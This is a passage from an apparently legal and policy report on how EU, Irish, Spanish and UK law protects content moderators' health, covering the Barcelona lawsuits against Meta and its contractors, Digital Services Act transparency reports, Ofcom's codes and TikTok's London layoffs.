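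The judge mentioned that the company had received an infringement notice but did not give the amount of the fine. The surcharge was a matter for separate proceedings.

### Claims after the site closed

In April 2025, Telus sent home as many as 2,000 people in Barcelona after Meta ended the contract, Landauro reported in *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. Telus later dismissed 2,062 workers under a package agreed with the main unions, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Former moderators kept bringing claims over their health, many against both Meta and its contractor.

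In June 2025, 29 moderators filed a criminal complaint against Meta and CCC, alleging offences against workers' rights and moral integrity, and serious injury through gross negligence. ARA's *Complaint against Meta* (2025) reported that they wanted to join a case about a moderator of Brazilian content that was already before Barcelona's Investigating Court No. 29.

According to the moderators' complaint, each moderator's load rose from 100 to 800 items a day, with five minutes of rest for the eyes every hour. In a seven-hour day, that leaves about 29 seconds per item. The complaint also alleges that "it was Meta who exercised real control over the work activity", and that nobody warned applicants about the violence they would see. No court has ruled on these allegations. As of November 2026, Meta faced no formal charge in the criminal case, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract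 after Barcelona job cuts* (2026).

In July 2025, 344 other moderators demanded compensation of up to €100,000 each from Meta, CCC and Telus, as Catalan News reported in *Hundreds of Facebook moderators in Barcelona file complaints* (2025). The claims could total €34.4 million. In October 2026 their law firm, Bastet, was preparing a claim of €200,000 to €500,000 for the family of a former moderator who had died by suicide that month. Barna News reported that the firm might add the claim to a collective lawsuit by about 700 former moderators.

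In a separate case over the dismissals, FIST, a small union, asked the Catalan High Court to annul them, arguing that the companies had moved the work to Austria, Germany and Slovakia to escape litigation in Spain. Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026) reported from the September hearing that the union had counted more than 1,200 pending claims before the dismissals, including injury claims and complaints of lower pay for southern European languages. The companies replied that Meta had decided to end its contracts and that the works council had agreed to the dismissals. If the union wins, the workers could get their jobs back.

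On 20 November 2026 Solé Altimira reported, in *La Justicia exige a Meta el contrato con la empresa que echó*, that the court had postponed its ruling until it received Meta's agreements with the contractor. The case is about dismissal, so a ruling would not decide whether the work made anyone ill. But the agreements could show how much control Meta had over the Barcelona site, an issue also in dispute in the injury claims.

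### The Irish actions

Ireland attracts these lawsuits because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. Chris Gray, who moderated Facebook there for the outsourcing company CPL in 2017 and 2018, sued both companies in the Irish High Court in 2019. He alleges psychological injury from repeated exposure to extremely disturbing content. His case was still pending when Wray interviewed him for *The 21st century hazardous job*, published no later than March 2025. Gray said he would refuse a settlement like the one Facebook reached with American moderators in 2020, because he wants a court to establish that the work is harmful.

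By 2025 there were about 30 such actions. Roughly 20 involve a second defendant in Ireland, and the others involve outsourcing companies abroad. The High Court chose three cases to test whether it could hear the claims involving companies abroad. The plaintiffs are two men who had worked for CCC in Essen, Germany, and a woman who had worked for it in Barcelona. They argue that they worked under Facebook's ultimate control and that the contractors owed them a duty of care. The defendants deny the claims.

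The dispute over jurisdiction depended on Brussels I Recast, an EU regulation. Normally a claimant sues a company in the company's home country. Article 8(1) allows a claimant to bring a foreign company into a case against a local one if the claims are so closely connected that separate trials could produce irreconcilable judgments. The moderators wanted to use Meta as the local company, or "anchor defendant".

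In April 2025 Mr Justice Conleth Bradley ruled against them, finding neither a close enough connection nor a risk of irreconcilable judgments. The Barcelona moderator faced a further difficulty because her employment contract gave the Spanish courts exclusive jurisdiction, according to the legal summary *Claims against content moderation contractors dismissed due to lack of jurisdiction* by Decisis.

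Reports differ on how far the ruling goes. The Irish Times' *Facebook content moderators cannot sue for psychological injuries in Ireland, court rules* (2025) says it ended the three moderators' actions in Ireland, while Decisis says the court dismissed their claims against the contractors. The narrower reading fits the regulation better, because Meta's European business is based in Dublin and a claimant could sue it there without relying on Article 8(1). Either way, moderators who worked abroad may have to sue the contractor and the platform in different countries, where each can blame the other.

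The ruling does not directly bind the remaining cases, and those with Irish co-defendants do not raise the same problem. At the time, the judge still had to decide whether the three could appeal. As of early December 2026, no decision on an appeal or judgment on the injuries appears to be public.

### Proving the cause when symptoms come late

Gray did not see a doctor until he broke down while telling a journalist about his work. He was then diagnosed with PTSD. Wray writes that the diagnosis came years after Gray lost the job, but Gray worked there until 2018 and sued in 2019, so the gap cannot have been much more than a year.

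Even a short gap between the work and the first medical records helps a defendant. The defendant can blame a later job, a divorce or an illness in the family, and there may be no records from the time of the work to contradict that explanation. The Barcelona moderator was in a better position because he fell ill while still employed and saw a psychiatrist within about two months of going on leave. Health checks before and during the job would have made it even easier to compare his health before and after he started, but his employer offered none.

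Late symptoms can also make the deadline for a claim uncertain. In Ireland, an injured person generally has two years to start a claim, counted from when they knew or should have known that they had a significant injury and that the defendant's conduct had caused it. If a moderator had nightmares during the job but was diagnosed three years later, the parties would probably dispute when the two years began.

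A negligence claimant must show that the videos caused the illness, as the Barcelona moderator did, and must also link the illness to something the defendant did wrong. If the company should have halved the number of graphic videos, it can argue that the other half would have caused the same illness. This is hard to disprove because researchers have not identified a safe amount. A failure to respond to early symptoms may be easier to connect with the harm, at least where a doctor can say that prompt treatment or a move to another queue would have prevented the worst of it.

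### Non-disclosure agreements and visas

Gray's employer had told him so forcefully never to talk about the work that he did not even tell his wife. Such secrecy can weaken a later claim, because people who don't describe their work to a doctor leave no medical record connecting it with their symptoms. It also keeps colleagues from comparing experiences, and a colleague's evidence about quotas or breaks could help prove a breach.

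The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Wray that moderators' contracts are "really NDAs disguised as work contracts". One former moderator in Berlin described her nightmares in detail but would not name the company that had dismissed her. In 2023 a member of the works council at Telus in Essen testified at a moderators' summit in the German parliament, and Telus then suspended him for breaching his agreement. Such an agreement is unlikely to stop a court from hearing an injury claim, but a moderator who has seen a colleague suspended for speaking in parliament may be reluctant to bring one.

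Casilli said that migrant moderators' right to stay often depends on their employment, so those who resign or speak out risk deportation. Casilli and other researchers held focus groups with moderators in Germany and Portugal for a study commissioned by The Left group in the European Parliament. Every participant at the Portuguese site was a migrant, as were most at the German sites. The risk varies by nationality. The Portuguese group included people from Russia, India and Turkey, but also people from Poland, who as EU citizens do not need a work visa.

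Fear did not stop all the Barcelona moderators from bringing claims. More than half of the workers whom Telus dismissed had already taken legal action over pay, according to The Straits Times, and the 29 moderators behind the criminal complaint had each gone to the labour inspectorate beforehand. But the 344 compensation claims came only after the site had closed. The workers may have felt freer to sue once they had no job to lose, or the closure may have brought them together with lawyers. FIST argues that the companies closed the site to get rid of people who were suing. If the Catalan High Court agrees, moderators elsewhere will have a concrete reason to fear bringing a claim, but also a precedent for getting their jobs back.

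## The EU Digital Services Act: disclosure about moderators

Injury claims like those in Barcelona and Dublin depend partly on facts that platforms rarely share, such as how many outsourced moderators they use and what support those moderators receive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes the largest platforms publish some of this information. It is an EU regulation, so unlike the Framework Directive it binds companies directly. It requires platforms to describe the support moderators get, but does not require anyone to provide it. The duty to protect moderators' health remains with their employer.

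### Articles 42, 20 and 35

| Provision | Duty-holder | Obligation | Who can impose a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 42(2)(a) and (b) | Very large platforms | Report every six months on moderators' numbers, languages, qualifications, training and support | European Commission |
| Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except small and micro businesses | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints | National regulators, or the Commission for very large platforms |
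| Article 35(1)(c) | Very large platforms and search engines | Reduce systemic risks, where appropriate by changing moderation or its resources | European Commission |

A platform counts as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it as such. The maximum fine for breaching any of these articles is 6 percent of global annual turnover. PYMNTS cited this figure in March 2026, when the Commission opened a case about child safety on Snapchat.

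Article 42 requires platforms to report the number of moderators and the "training and support given to such staff". A platform that gives moderators only a leaflet about stress would comply if it reported this accurately. It would breach the article if it left support out of the report or invented a counselling service. A moderator therefore cannot complain under Article 42 about having no access to a counsellor.

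The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* suggests that very large search engines must also report on their moderation teams, but Article 42(2) and the official reporting template limit this duty to platforms.

Article 20 lets users challenge moderation decisions through the platform itself, free of charge. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. The Act does not define the qualifications. It also does not specify whether a person must review each complaint or may oversee software that handles thousands of them.

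That question affects how much work remains for people. Users filed 165 million internal appeals in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed their decisions in 30 percent of cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. If a person had spent 30 seconds on each appeal, the work would have occupied about 430 full-time moderators for both years, assuming 1,600 working hours a year. Some of them would have watched disturbing videos that a colleague had already judged.

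Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from a service, such as the spread of illegal content. One possible measure it lists is adding moderation resources. A platform could hire Croatian-speaking moderators before an election, but it could also buy better software. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, a report by the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, included changes to moderation systems among the measures that platforms use or could use.

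A lawyer could argue that harm to moderators is itself a systemic risk under the Act, but a regulator would probably reject the argument. Systemic risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every worker a right to healthy and safe working conditions. They also include serious harm to a person's mental well-being, and the Act does not expressly say that the person has to be a user. Platforms must consider how their moderation systems contribute to these risks. However, the Act's purpose is to protect people who use online services, and the European Commission's overview refers to "users' physical and mental wellbeing".

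### What the reporting template asks

In the Act's first years, each platform chose its own format for its transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with a common template for data collected from 1 July 2025. The first harmonised reports, covering the second half of 2025, came out in February 2026, and the next round followed in August.

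The template has a human resources table that asks for three figures:

- internal moderators, whom the provider of the service employs directly
- external moderators, who work under contract for the provider and whose employer is outside its corporate group
- moderators who understand each official EU language at level B2 (upper intermediate) or above.

The totals are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. This makes sense for measuring capacity, but it understates how many people see the material. A moderator who reads German, French and English counts under all three languages but only once in the total.

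The table should include outsourced moderators outside the EU if they work on the service offered in the EU, because the definition of external moderators has no geographical limit. For example, it should include a moderator in Tunis who reviews French posts from Marseille, but need not include a colleague who reviews only Tunisian posts. The table has no column for the country where moderators work or for the name of the outsourcing company. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 1,000 external moderators are in Lisbon or Nairobi, or which country's safety law protects them.

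The definitions also leave some people out if platforms apply them literally. A moderator on the payroll of the platform's German subsidiary may be neither a direct employee of the Irish company that provides the service nor an employee of an outside contractor. A self-employed reviewer on a task website has no employer. Article 42 refers more broadly to the "human resources" that a platform dedicates to moderation, so a platform should arguably count both kinds of worker, but the table has no obvious place for them.

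Information about support goes into a separate qualitative template. It has free-text fields for moderators' qualifications, training and support, and for how the platform counts moderators, with a limit of 5,000 characters each. For training, the platform must give the type, frequency and content. For support, it must state what is available, "including mental and physical". The instructions do not require the platform to report how often support is available, how many moderators use it or whether they lose a bonus while they are with a counsellor.

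Under the Commission's instructions, a report is incomplete if the platform omits part of a template without a specific and objective reason. But a platform can still answer with one vague paragraph, which is hard to challenge when the template sets no minimum content.

The reports also do not show how many posts each moderator reviews. They give the number of measures, such as removals, that a platform took without automation, but moderators also review posts that they leave up. Suppose a platform with 1,000 full-time moderators reports 6 million of these measures in six months. Over 125 working days, that is 48 measures per moderator per day. If only one reviewed post in ten breaks a rule, each moderator reviews 480 posts a day. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those posts are violent.

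### What platforms disclose about support

The new format makes headcounts easier to find. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the first harmonised report on Snapchat, is a set of spreadsheets with one file for human resources and another for the qualitative answers. Snap published it on 27 February and replaced it on 1 April with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). The Commission allows such corrections if companies mark the new version and keep the old one online, so anyone comparing platforms has to check which version a figure comes from.

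Support is harder to compare because each platform describes it in its own words. For example, X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, which predates the template, mentions online resources and regular group and individual sessions with mental health professionals. Moderators also attend sessions on resilience, self-care and vicarious trauma under a "mandatory wellness plan".

This support goes beyond written advice about stress, but X doesn't say how long a session lasts or whether the hourly quota is reduced to allow time for it. X also doesn't mention any exposure limit in its account of support. The passage appears under a heading about staff who process legal requests. X includes contractors' employees in that group, but it is unclear whether everyone else who moderates for X gets the same support.

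X describes training at much greater length. New moderators take classes, shadow colleagues and receive coaching on the same day that a checker finds an error. The stated aim is to improve "enforcement performance and quality scores". This description of accuracy training is not evidence that moderators received the training on health risks that EU safety law requires.

Under qualifications, X lists how long its moderators have been in their current role. About a third (422) had been in that role for a year or less, which could reflect high turnover, recent hiring or transfers between teams. The tenure figures add up to 1,329 people, although X gives the size of its moderation team as 1,275.

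These disclosures could still help moderators indirectly. If a platform states publicly that all external moderators have individual counselling, a moderator whose employer refuses it can cite that statement. The Commission runs an online tool through which insiders can anonymously report harmful practices at very large platforms, including in moderation. In an injury claim, a platform's description of vicarious trauma sessions could help to show that the platform knew about the risk, but it would not prove that the platform owed the moderator a duty of care.

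### Moderators per million users

*Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation* (Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, 2026) compares platforms' staffing using the first reports under the Act, from 2023. The researchers calculated each platform's ratio of moderators to users and counted how many of 22 official EU languages its moderators covered. They left out Maltese, which no platform covered, and Irish, which they assumed platforms counted under English.

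| Platform | Moderators per million users | Languages covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 41.85 | 22 |
| Snapchat | 17.49 | 10 |
| X | 11.81 | 7 |
| Meta | 4.83 | 21 |
| YouTube | 4.15 | 22 |
| LinkedIn | 3.25 | 7 |
| Pinterest | 0.97 | 9 |

The differences are large, but some of the statistics cannot be right. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez report an average of 10.27 moderators per million users with a standard deviation of 322,289.72, which is impossible for ratios between 0.97 and 41.85. The standard deviation of the seven ratios in the table is about 14. The paper also gives an average of 298 English-speaking moderators per million users, but its figures for the seven platforms average about 112. Those figures include zero English-speaking moderators at LinkedIn, which is hard to believe.

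The ratios may not measure the same thing either. X says in its later report that its moderators handle posts from around the world, not only from the EU. If that was also true in 2023, dividing their number by the number of EU users makes X look better staffed than it was. The 2026 reports have clearer definitions, so repeating the study with them would be more informative.

Even correct moderator-to-user ratios would be a poor measure of workload. TikTok has ten times as many moderators per user as YouTube, but its users may post more, and its software may send more of those posts to human moderators. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez recognise this problem and recommend that platforms also report how much content users produce. Their example is YouTube, where each moderator would have to watch 389.8 hours of new video a day to see everything. Software does most of the checking, so this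 figure supports the case for automation but does not estimate any moderator's actual workload.

They conclude that the platforms comply with the Act even though incomplete language coverage and poor working conditions put users and moderators at risk. The language figures support part of this conclusion, despite the errors. Their evidence on working conditions comes from other research, because the transparency reports contain no data on quotas, exposure or health. Their inference that the platforms comply is also weak, because it relies on the Commission having raised no objection to staffing, and the Commission may have had other priorities.

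### Removal deadlines and the pace of work

A law that makes platforms remove posts quickly could put more pressure on the people who review them. The strictest EU deadline comes from a 2021 regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022. Companies of any size that host users' content must remove terrorist material throughout the EU within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. A company that systematically or persistently misses the deadline can be fined up to 4 percent of its global turnover.

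The effect on moderators is probably smaller than the deadline suggests. The authority has already decided that the material is terrorist content, so the company mainly has to find the post and remove it, though it may object to an order that contains an obvious error. Companies also use software to find terrorist content before any order arrives. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes a combination of machine learning, language models and simpler rules for spotting suspicious patterns.

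User notices are a more likely source of pressure than removal orders because there are far more of them. X's six-month report lists only 14 removal orders from EU authorities, with median handling times of 5.7 to 46.8 hours depending on the country and type of content. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle notices in a timely manner but sets no deadline in hours. However, a platform that knows about illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it does not remove the content "expeditiously".

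The template adds an incentive for platforms to act quickly. They must publish the median time they take to act on notices, but not how many seconds a moderator has for each decision. A manager can improve the published figure by hiring people, automating more or raising the quota, but only raising the quota necessarily makes moderators work faster.

A short deadline matters most when notices arrive in bursts. Suppose that 60 notices arrive in the same evening hour and each needs five minutes, which makes five hours of work. One moderator can handle them if the deadline is five hours. If the deadline is one hour, the platform needs five moderators, or it can keep two and make them decide each notice in two minutes. The deadline means that the platform needs more capacity at the peak, and the company chooses whether to get it by adding staff or by making moderators work faster. The Portuguese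 moderator on the understaffed evening shift was in the same position as the two moderators in this example.

TikTok's figures give little support to the idea that the Act also encourages hiring. Euronews (2024) reported that the number of TikTok's moderators for the EU rose from 6,287 at the end of 2023 to 6,354 in the first half of 2024, with fewer people working in English, French and German and more without a specific language. By the end of December 2024 the number had fallen to 5,807, according to Social Media Today, a net loss of 480 people in about a year, with the Act in force throughout. TikTok might have cut more without the Act, but there are no comparable reports from before it to test this.

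The case for automation is stronger. Software can process a burst of notices at any hour and remove known terrorist videos without anyone watching them again. But platforms also have commercial reasons to automate, as Meta's cuts to outside contractors suggest, so the Act is not the only reason moderators no longer see some posts. Article 20 may also add to the harder mix of work that UNI Global Union expects, because people must supervise the handling of complaints.

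No evidence yet separates the effect of the Act from the effect of targets that companies set for their own reasons. Some of the worst accounts of pace in UNI Global Union's interviews came from Tunisia, where EU deadlines may apply to some of the posts, but moderators can also earn productivity bonuses. Tighter deadlines are therefore a plausible cause of pressure in some European queues, especially in the evening, but they are unlikely to be the main reason moderators decide in seconds.

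### Enforcement and review

The Commission has used its powers mainly on behalf of users and researchers. In July 2026, after finding X in breach, it accepted the company's plan to comply with transparency duties and give researchers access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The plan is meant to help outsiders monitor X's systemic risks. The case was not about support for moderators.

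Access to data could nevertheless produce better information about moderation work. Researchers approved by a national regulator may request a platform's internal data to assess whether its measures against systemic risks are adequate. A researcher could argue that this requires knowing how many posts each moderator reviews, because exhausted people make more mistakes. The request would have to concern risks to users or society, so it could cover working conditions only as a cause of those risks.

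The European Commission has presented the Act's results in similar terms. In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), it highlighted the decisions that users got reversed. Two weeks later, in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), it welcomed the new template because researchers, journalists and citizens could compare platforms more easily, but did not mention the fields on moderators' training and support.

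The Act does not require the Commission to examine moderators' working conditions when it reviews the law. The Commission had to report by November 2025 on which services count as very large and how the Act interacts with other EU laws. A broader evaluation is due by November 2027 and must cover, among other things, complaints, the burden on small businesses, enforcement and freedom of expression. The Commission could examine moderators' workload under complaints, since complaint handling under Article 20 depends on qualified staff.

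## The United Kingdom: the Online Safety Act and the Health and Safety at Work Act

The United Kingdom also protects users and workers through separate laws. The Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Employers must protect their workers under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Ofcom's codes go further than the EU's reporting rules by recommending how platforms should staff and train their moderation teams, but they include no measure on moderators' health. When TikTok cut hundreds of moderation jobs in London, the dismissed workers turned to a third body of law, which covers unions and dismissal.

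### What Ofcom recommends for moderation teams

Platforms' duties on illegal content have been enforceable since March 2025, according to the law firm Bates Wells. A platform that adopts the measures in Ofcom's code counts as complying with those duties. It may use other methods if it records how they meet the duties.

Every service within the code's scope should review suspected illegal content and swiftly take down what breaks the law. The detailed measures on moderation teams apply only to services with more than seven million monthly UK users, or with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft published in June with some amendments not yet in force, contains four such measures:

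- **Performance targets.** The platform sets targets for the time it takes to act and for the accuracy of decisions, and balances the two.
- **Resourcing.** It provides enough capacity to meet those targets, taking account of the languages its UK users need and of events that could cause a surge in posts.
- **Training and materials.** It prepares paid staff for their role and fills gaps in their understanding of particular illegal harms.
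- **Volunteers.** It gives them materials, but the code does not recommend training.

Ofcom leaves platforms to set their own targets. It explained in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), its statement on the first version of the code, that it had rejected detailed rules because it lacked evidence for them and saw no consensus on the best way to moderate. One platform can therefore aim to review reports within a day and another within an hour.

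The accuracy target gives moderators some indirect protection, because a quota so high that they remove lawful posts by mistake would be hard to reconcile with the required balance. But a platform could meet both its speed and accuracy targets even if its moderators were ill. Accuracy scores can also add to the pressure, as they did for the moderators in UNI Global Union's report who had to rewatch videos until they judged them correctly.

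The resourcing measure could do more for moderators, because Ofcom recognises that targets protect users only if platforms have the capacity to meet them. Ofcom cites research suggesting that hiring more moderators can shorten the time harmful posts stay online. However, platforms choose their own mix of people and software, and Ofcom declined to set the minimum investment standards that the National Crime Agency had requested.

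The training measure in Ofcom's code covers moderators whom a platform employs or contracts. The code recommends teaching them to recognise terrorist content, for example, but does not recommend teaching them how to cope with watching it. Ofcom estimates that initial training takes two to six weeks and costs £3,000 to £18,000 per moderator.

Some child protection groups wanted volunteers to receive training too. Ofcom replied that some platforms rely on large numbers of volunteers and that it could not yet say when the benefit would justify the cost. A volunteer may therefore see the same material as a paid moderator, but with less preparation.

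Another measure in the code requires someone to look at suspected child abuse images. Certain platforms should use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with a list of known abuse images. Human moderators should then review an "appropriate proportion" of the matches. When choosing that proportion, the platform should consider the accuracy of the technology and the importance of not reporting innocent images to the authorities. The code does not mention the moderators' health.

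If the software finds 10,000 matches a month and the platform reviews 5 percent, its moderators look at 500 images. The measure probably reduces exposure overall, but it doesn't limit how many of the 500 one moderator can be assigned. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* would apply a similar rule to intimate images shared without consent.

### Ofcom's answer on moderators' wellbeing

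Several organisations raised moderators' health when Ofcom consulted on the code in November 2023. Ofcom summarises their comments in an annex to its 2024 statement. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, argued that stricter moderation requirements would worsen existing stress and trauma. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, proposed requirements on pay, quotas and wellbeing support for in-house and outsourced moderators.

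Ofcom replied that it could not make recommendations about moderators' wellbeing "unless there is evidence of an effect on user safety", and that the responses had provided none. This limit on its powers follows from the Act's purpose, but Ofcom's claim that the responses contained no such evidence is debatable.

Zevo Health, a company that sells wellbeing services for moderators, had explained in its response how harm to moderators could also harm users. High targets and little control over work can cause burnout, which impairs concentration and makes people more likely to quit. Teams that are exhausted or short of experienced staff may remove illegal content more slowly and less accurately. The company cited a study that followed up 102 employees after a year and linked burnout to poorer mental functioning and job performance. It also cited research on staff turnover in American primary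 care and among nurses in Ghana.

None of those three studies measured moderators' decisions, so the evidence was indirect. But Ofcom accepted later in the annex that stress from time targets "could lead to poor decision-making". It left platforms to judge whether their targets were harming moderators and, if so, to adjust the targets.

The platforms probably already hold better evidence, because they track moderators' speed and accuracy. They could compare error rates before and after a change in quota, or between moderators who see a lot of violent material and those who see little. Ofcom has legal powers to demand information for its online safety work, so it does not have to wait for campaigners to obtain this data. If errors rose with exposure or pace, Ofcom would have evidence of the link to users' safety that it says it needs.

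No later measure has filled the gap. Ofcom consulted on further safety measures in 2025, including changes to recommendation systems and plans for crises, as SCL's *Ofcom consults on additional online protections* (2025) reported. The index of Ofcom's June 2026 *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* includes new measures on crises and intimate images, but none on counselling, exposure limits or moderators' workload. The crisis measures could add to the strain on moderators, since a platform responding to a terrorist attack may need them to review many violent videos at short notice.

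In its 2024 estimate of moderation costs, Ofcom says platforms "may also decide to offer" mental health support. It adds in a footnote that platforms that employ moderators directly will need to consider their duty of care. That duty comes from other laws, which make protecting moderators' health less optional than the estimate suggests.

### The employer's duty

Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer must weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The lawyer Leeman (2026) explains in *World Day for Safety and Health at Work 2026* that the duty covers psychological as well as physical harm.

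In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Once prosecutors had shown that the work exposed moderators to a real risk, the hypothetical outsourcing company would have to justify its refusal to hire three more moderators to slow the pace. Prosecutors would not have to prove that 120 videos an hour was the right limit.

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act extends an employer's duty to people it does not employ but whose health its business may affect. In 1996 the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the conviction of Associated Octel, a chemical company, over burns suffered by a contractor's employee while repairing a tank at its plant. The judges treated the repair as part of Octel's own business.

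A prosecutor could argue that moderation is likewise part of running a social network, especially where the platform sets the quotas and supplies the software. This gives outsourced moderators in Britain a better argument against the platform than the EU's Framework Directive does, because the directive imposes duties on the platform only where the companies share a workplace. But the argument appears untested for moderation, and a platform whose moderators work in another company's building could try to distinguish the Octel case, where the contractor was working on Octel's site.

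The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 put much of the Framework Directive into British law and still apply after Brexit. They require employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, review it after significant changes and provide health surveillance where the risks make it appropriate. Employers must also apply the directive's principles of prevention, so an employer in Britain cannot rely on counselling alone either.

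A moderator who falls ill generally cannot claim damages simply because the employer breached the Act or these regulations, and would normally have to sue for negligence. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal said that an employer offering a confidential counselling service was unlikely to be in breach of its duty over stress. In *Intel v Daw* (2007), the same court held that such a service did not excuse an employer that had failed to reduce an employee's excessive workload. A moderator with an impossible quota could rely on *Daw*, but it is a less direct precedent for one whose main complaint is the videos themselves.

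### The stress standards and inspections from 2026

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes Management Standards for work-related stress. They cover six areas, which could apply to moderation as follows:

| Area | What it covers | Example in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Workload, work patterns and environment | An hourly quota that leaves no time for breaks |
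| Control | People's say in how they work | Freedom to pause or skip a video |
| Support | Help from managers and colleagues | Counselling that does not reduce a bonus |
| Relationships | Conflict and unacceptable behaviour | A manager who punishes complaints |
| Role | Clear and compatible responsibilities | Speed and accuracy targets that nobody can meet together |
| Change | How the employer handles reorganisation | Consultation before AI takes over part of a queue |

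The standards are guidance, so an employer can use another method to assess stress. They focus on how work is organised, so they are better suited to assessing the risks from quotas than from traumatic content. The HSE's accompanying questionnaire has 35 items on matters such as deadlines, breaks and support from managers, but none on disturbing material. A moderation company could score well on it and still overlook secondary traumatic stress. A sound assessment would also need to record what moderators see and how it affects them.

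According to Leeman, the HSE has indicated that its inspections will focus increasingly on psychological ill health from 2026. Leeman also reports that in December 2025 the HSE sent a university a notification of contravention, a formal letter identifying a material breach of the law, over its management of work-related stress. A notification is milder than prosecution, but this one shows that inspectors will treat poor stress management as a breach even without a physical hazard.

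HSE inspectors may never visit moderators, because local councils, not the HSE, enforce health and safety law in most private offices, and a moderation centre would normally count as one. Under a national code, councils are meant to concentrate proactive inspections on activities that the HSE lists as high risk and on workplaces with evidence of poor management. For many moderators, a complaint to the council is therefore more likely to lead to an inspection than the HSE's new focus is. The HSE advises workers to raise stress with their employer first, and generally considers investigating only if there is evidence that several people are affected. Complaints or survey results from a whole team would therefore be more likely to prompt an investigation than one person's sick note.

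### Who enforces which law

| Law | Main duty-holder | Enforcement | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | Platform | Ofcom | Fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Health and Safety at Work Act and 1999 regulations | Employer | HSE or local council | Orders to improve, or prosecution with unlimited fines |
| Law on unfair dismissal and union membership | Employer | Employment tribunal, after a worker brings a claim | Mainly compensation |

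Ofcom and the HSE do not appear to have published any agreement on moderators' health. Ofcom belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the data protection, competition and financial regulators, but the HSE is not a member.

Cooperation could help both regulators. Ofcom can demand a platform's targets and staffing plans, while workplace inspectors can examine rotas, sickness records and risk assessments. If a platform's decisions became less accurate after job cuts, the inspectors' records might show whether exhaustion contributed.

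### TikTok's job cuts in London

Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company planned to use more AI and to move work to other European offices and outside contractors. Lynda Ouazar, one of the dismissed moderators, had worked there for three years. She told Elton that the content she moderated included terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse.

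The announcement came shortly before a vote on whether TikTok should recognise a union for the moderators, who were organising with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. The union accused TikTok of trying to stop them from unionising. TikTok said the cuts were part of a global reorganisation begun the year before.

Former moderators took the dispute to an employment tribunal, claiming unfair dismissal and unlawful treatment over their union activity. TikTok rejects the claims. Dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason is union membership or activity, so the case depends on why TikTok dismissed them. The timing supports the moderators' account, but the company can point to similar cuts elsewhere, including in Berlin. The moderators do not have to show that the work made them ill or that users became less safe. Even if they win, they are more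 likely to get compensation than their jobs back.

The union drive also came too early to benefit from new rules that help unions gain access to workplaces. Days after those rules took effect, Prospect secured the right to speak to Google's UK staff, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. Moderators who organise now may find it easier to meet a union at work, but employers can still cut jobs after granting access.

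Parliament's questions were mainly about users. In autumn 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked TikTok for evidence that the cuts would not make the platform less safe. TikTok defended the reorganisation, saying it would make moderation faster and more effective with better technology.

TikTok's figures do not settle Onwurah's question. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them with automated detection, according to Elton. The remaining 3 percent would be about 5.6 million videos, or 62,000 a day. People also review appeals and videos that stay up, which these figures do not count. The figures also do not show how many removals were mistakes or how many harmful videos the software missed.

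Before a platform significantly changes how its service operates, the Online Safety Act requires it to assess how the change could affect the risk of illegal content. Replacing a large share of human review with AI would arguably count as such a change. Ofcom could ask TikTok for that assessment and investigate if removals became slower or less accurate. But it could not order TikTok to keep the London team merely because people had done the work before, since platforms may choose how much to automate.

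Health and safety law cannot prevent redundancies either, but it applies to how TikTok treats the moderators who remain in Britain. TikTok would have to review its risk assessment to see whether the change has made their work more or less distressing. It should also consider the stress of the reorganisation itself, which the HSE's standards cover under "change".

When TikTok moves moderation work abroad, the moderators there may still decide whether a video stays up for users in Britain, and the Online Safety Act applies to TikTok's handling of that video. But protection of the moderators' health depends on the safety law of the country where they work.

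## The EU AI Act and other AI laws

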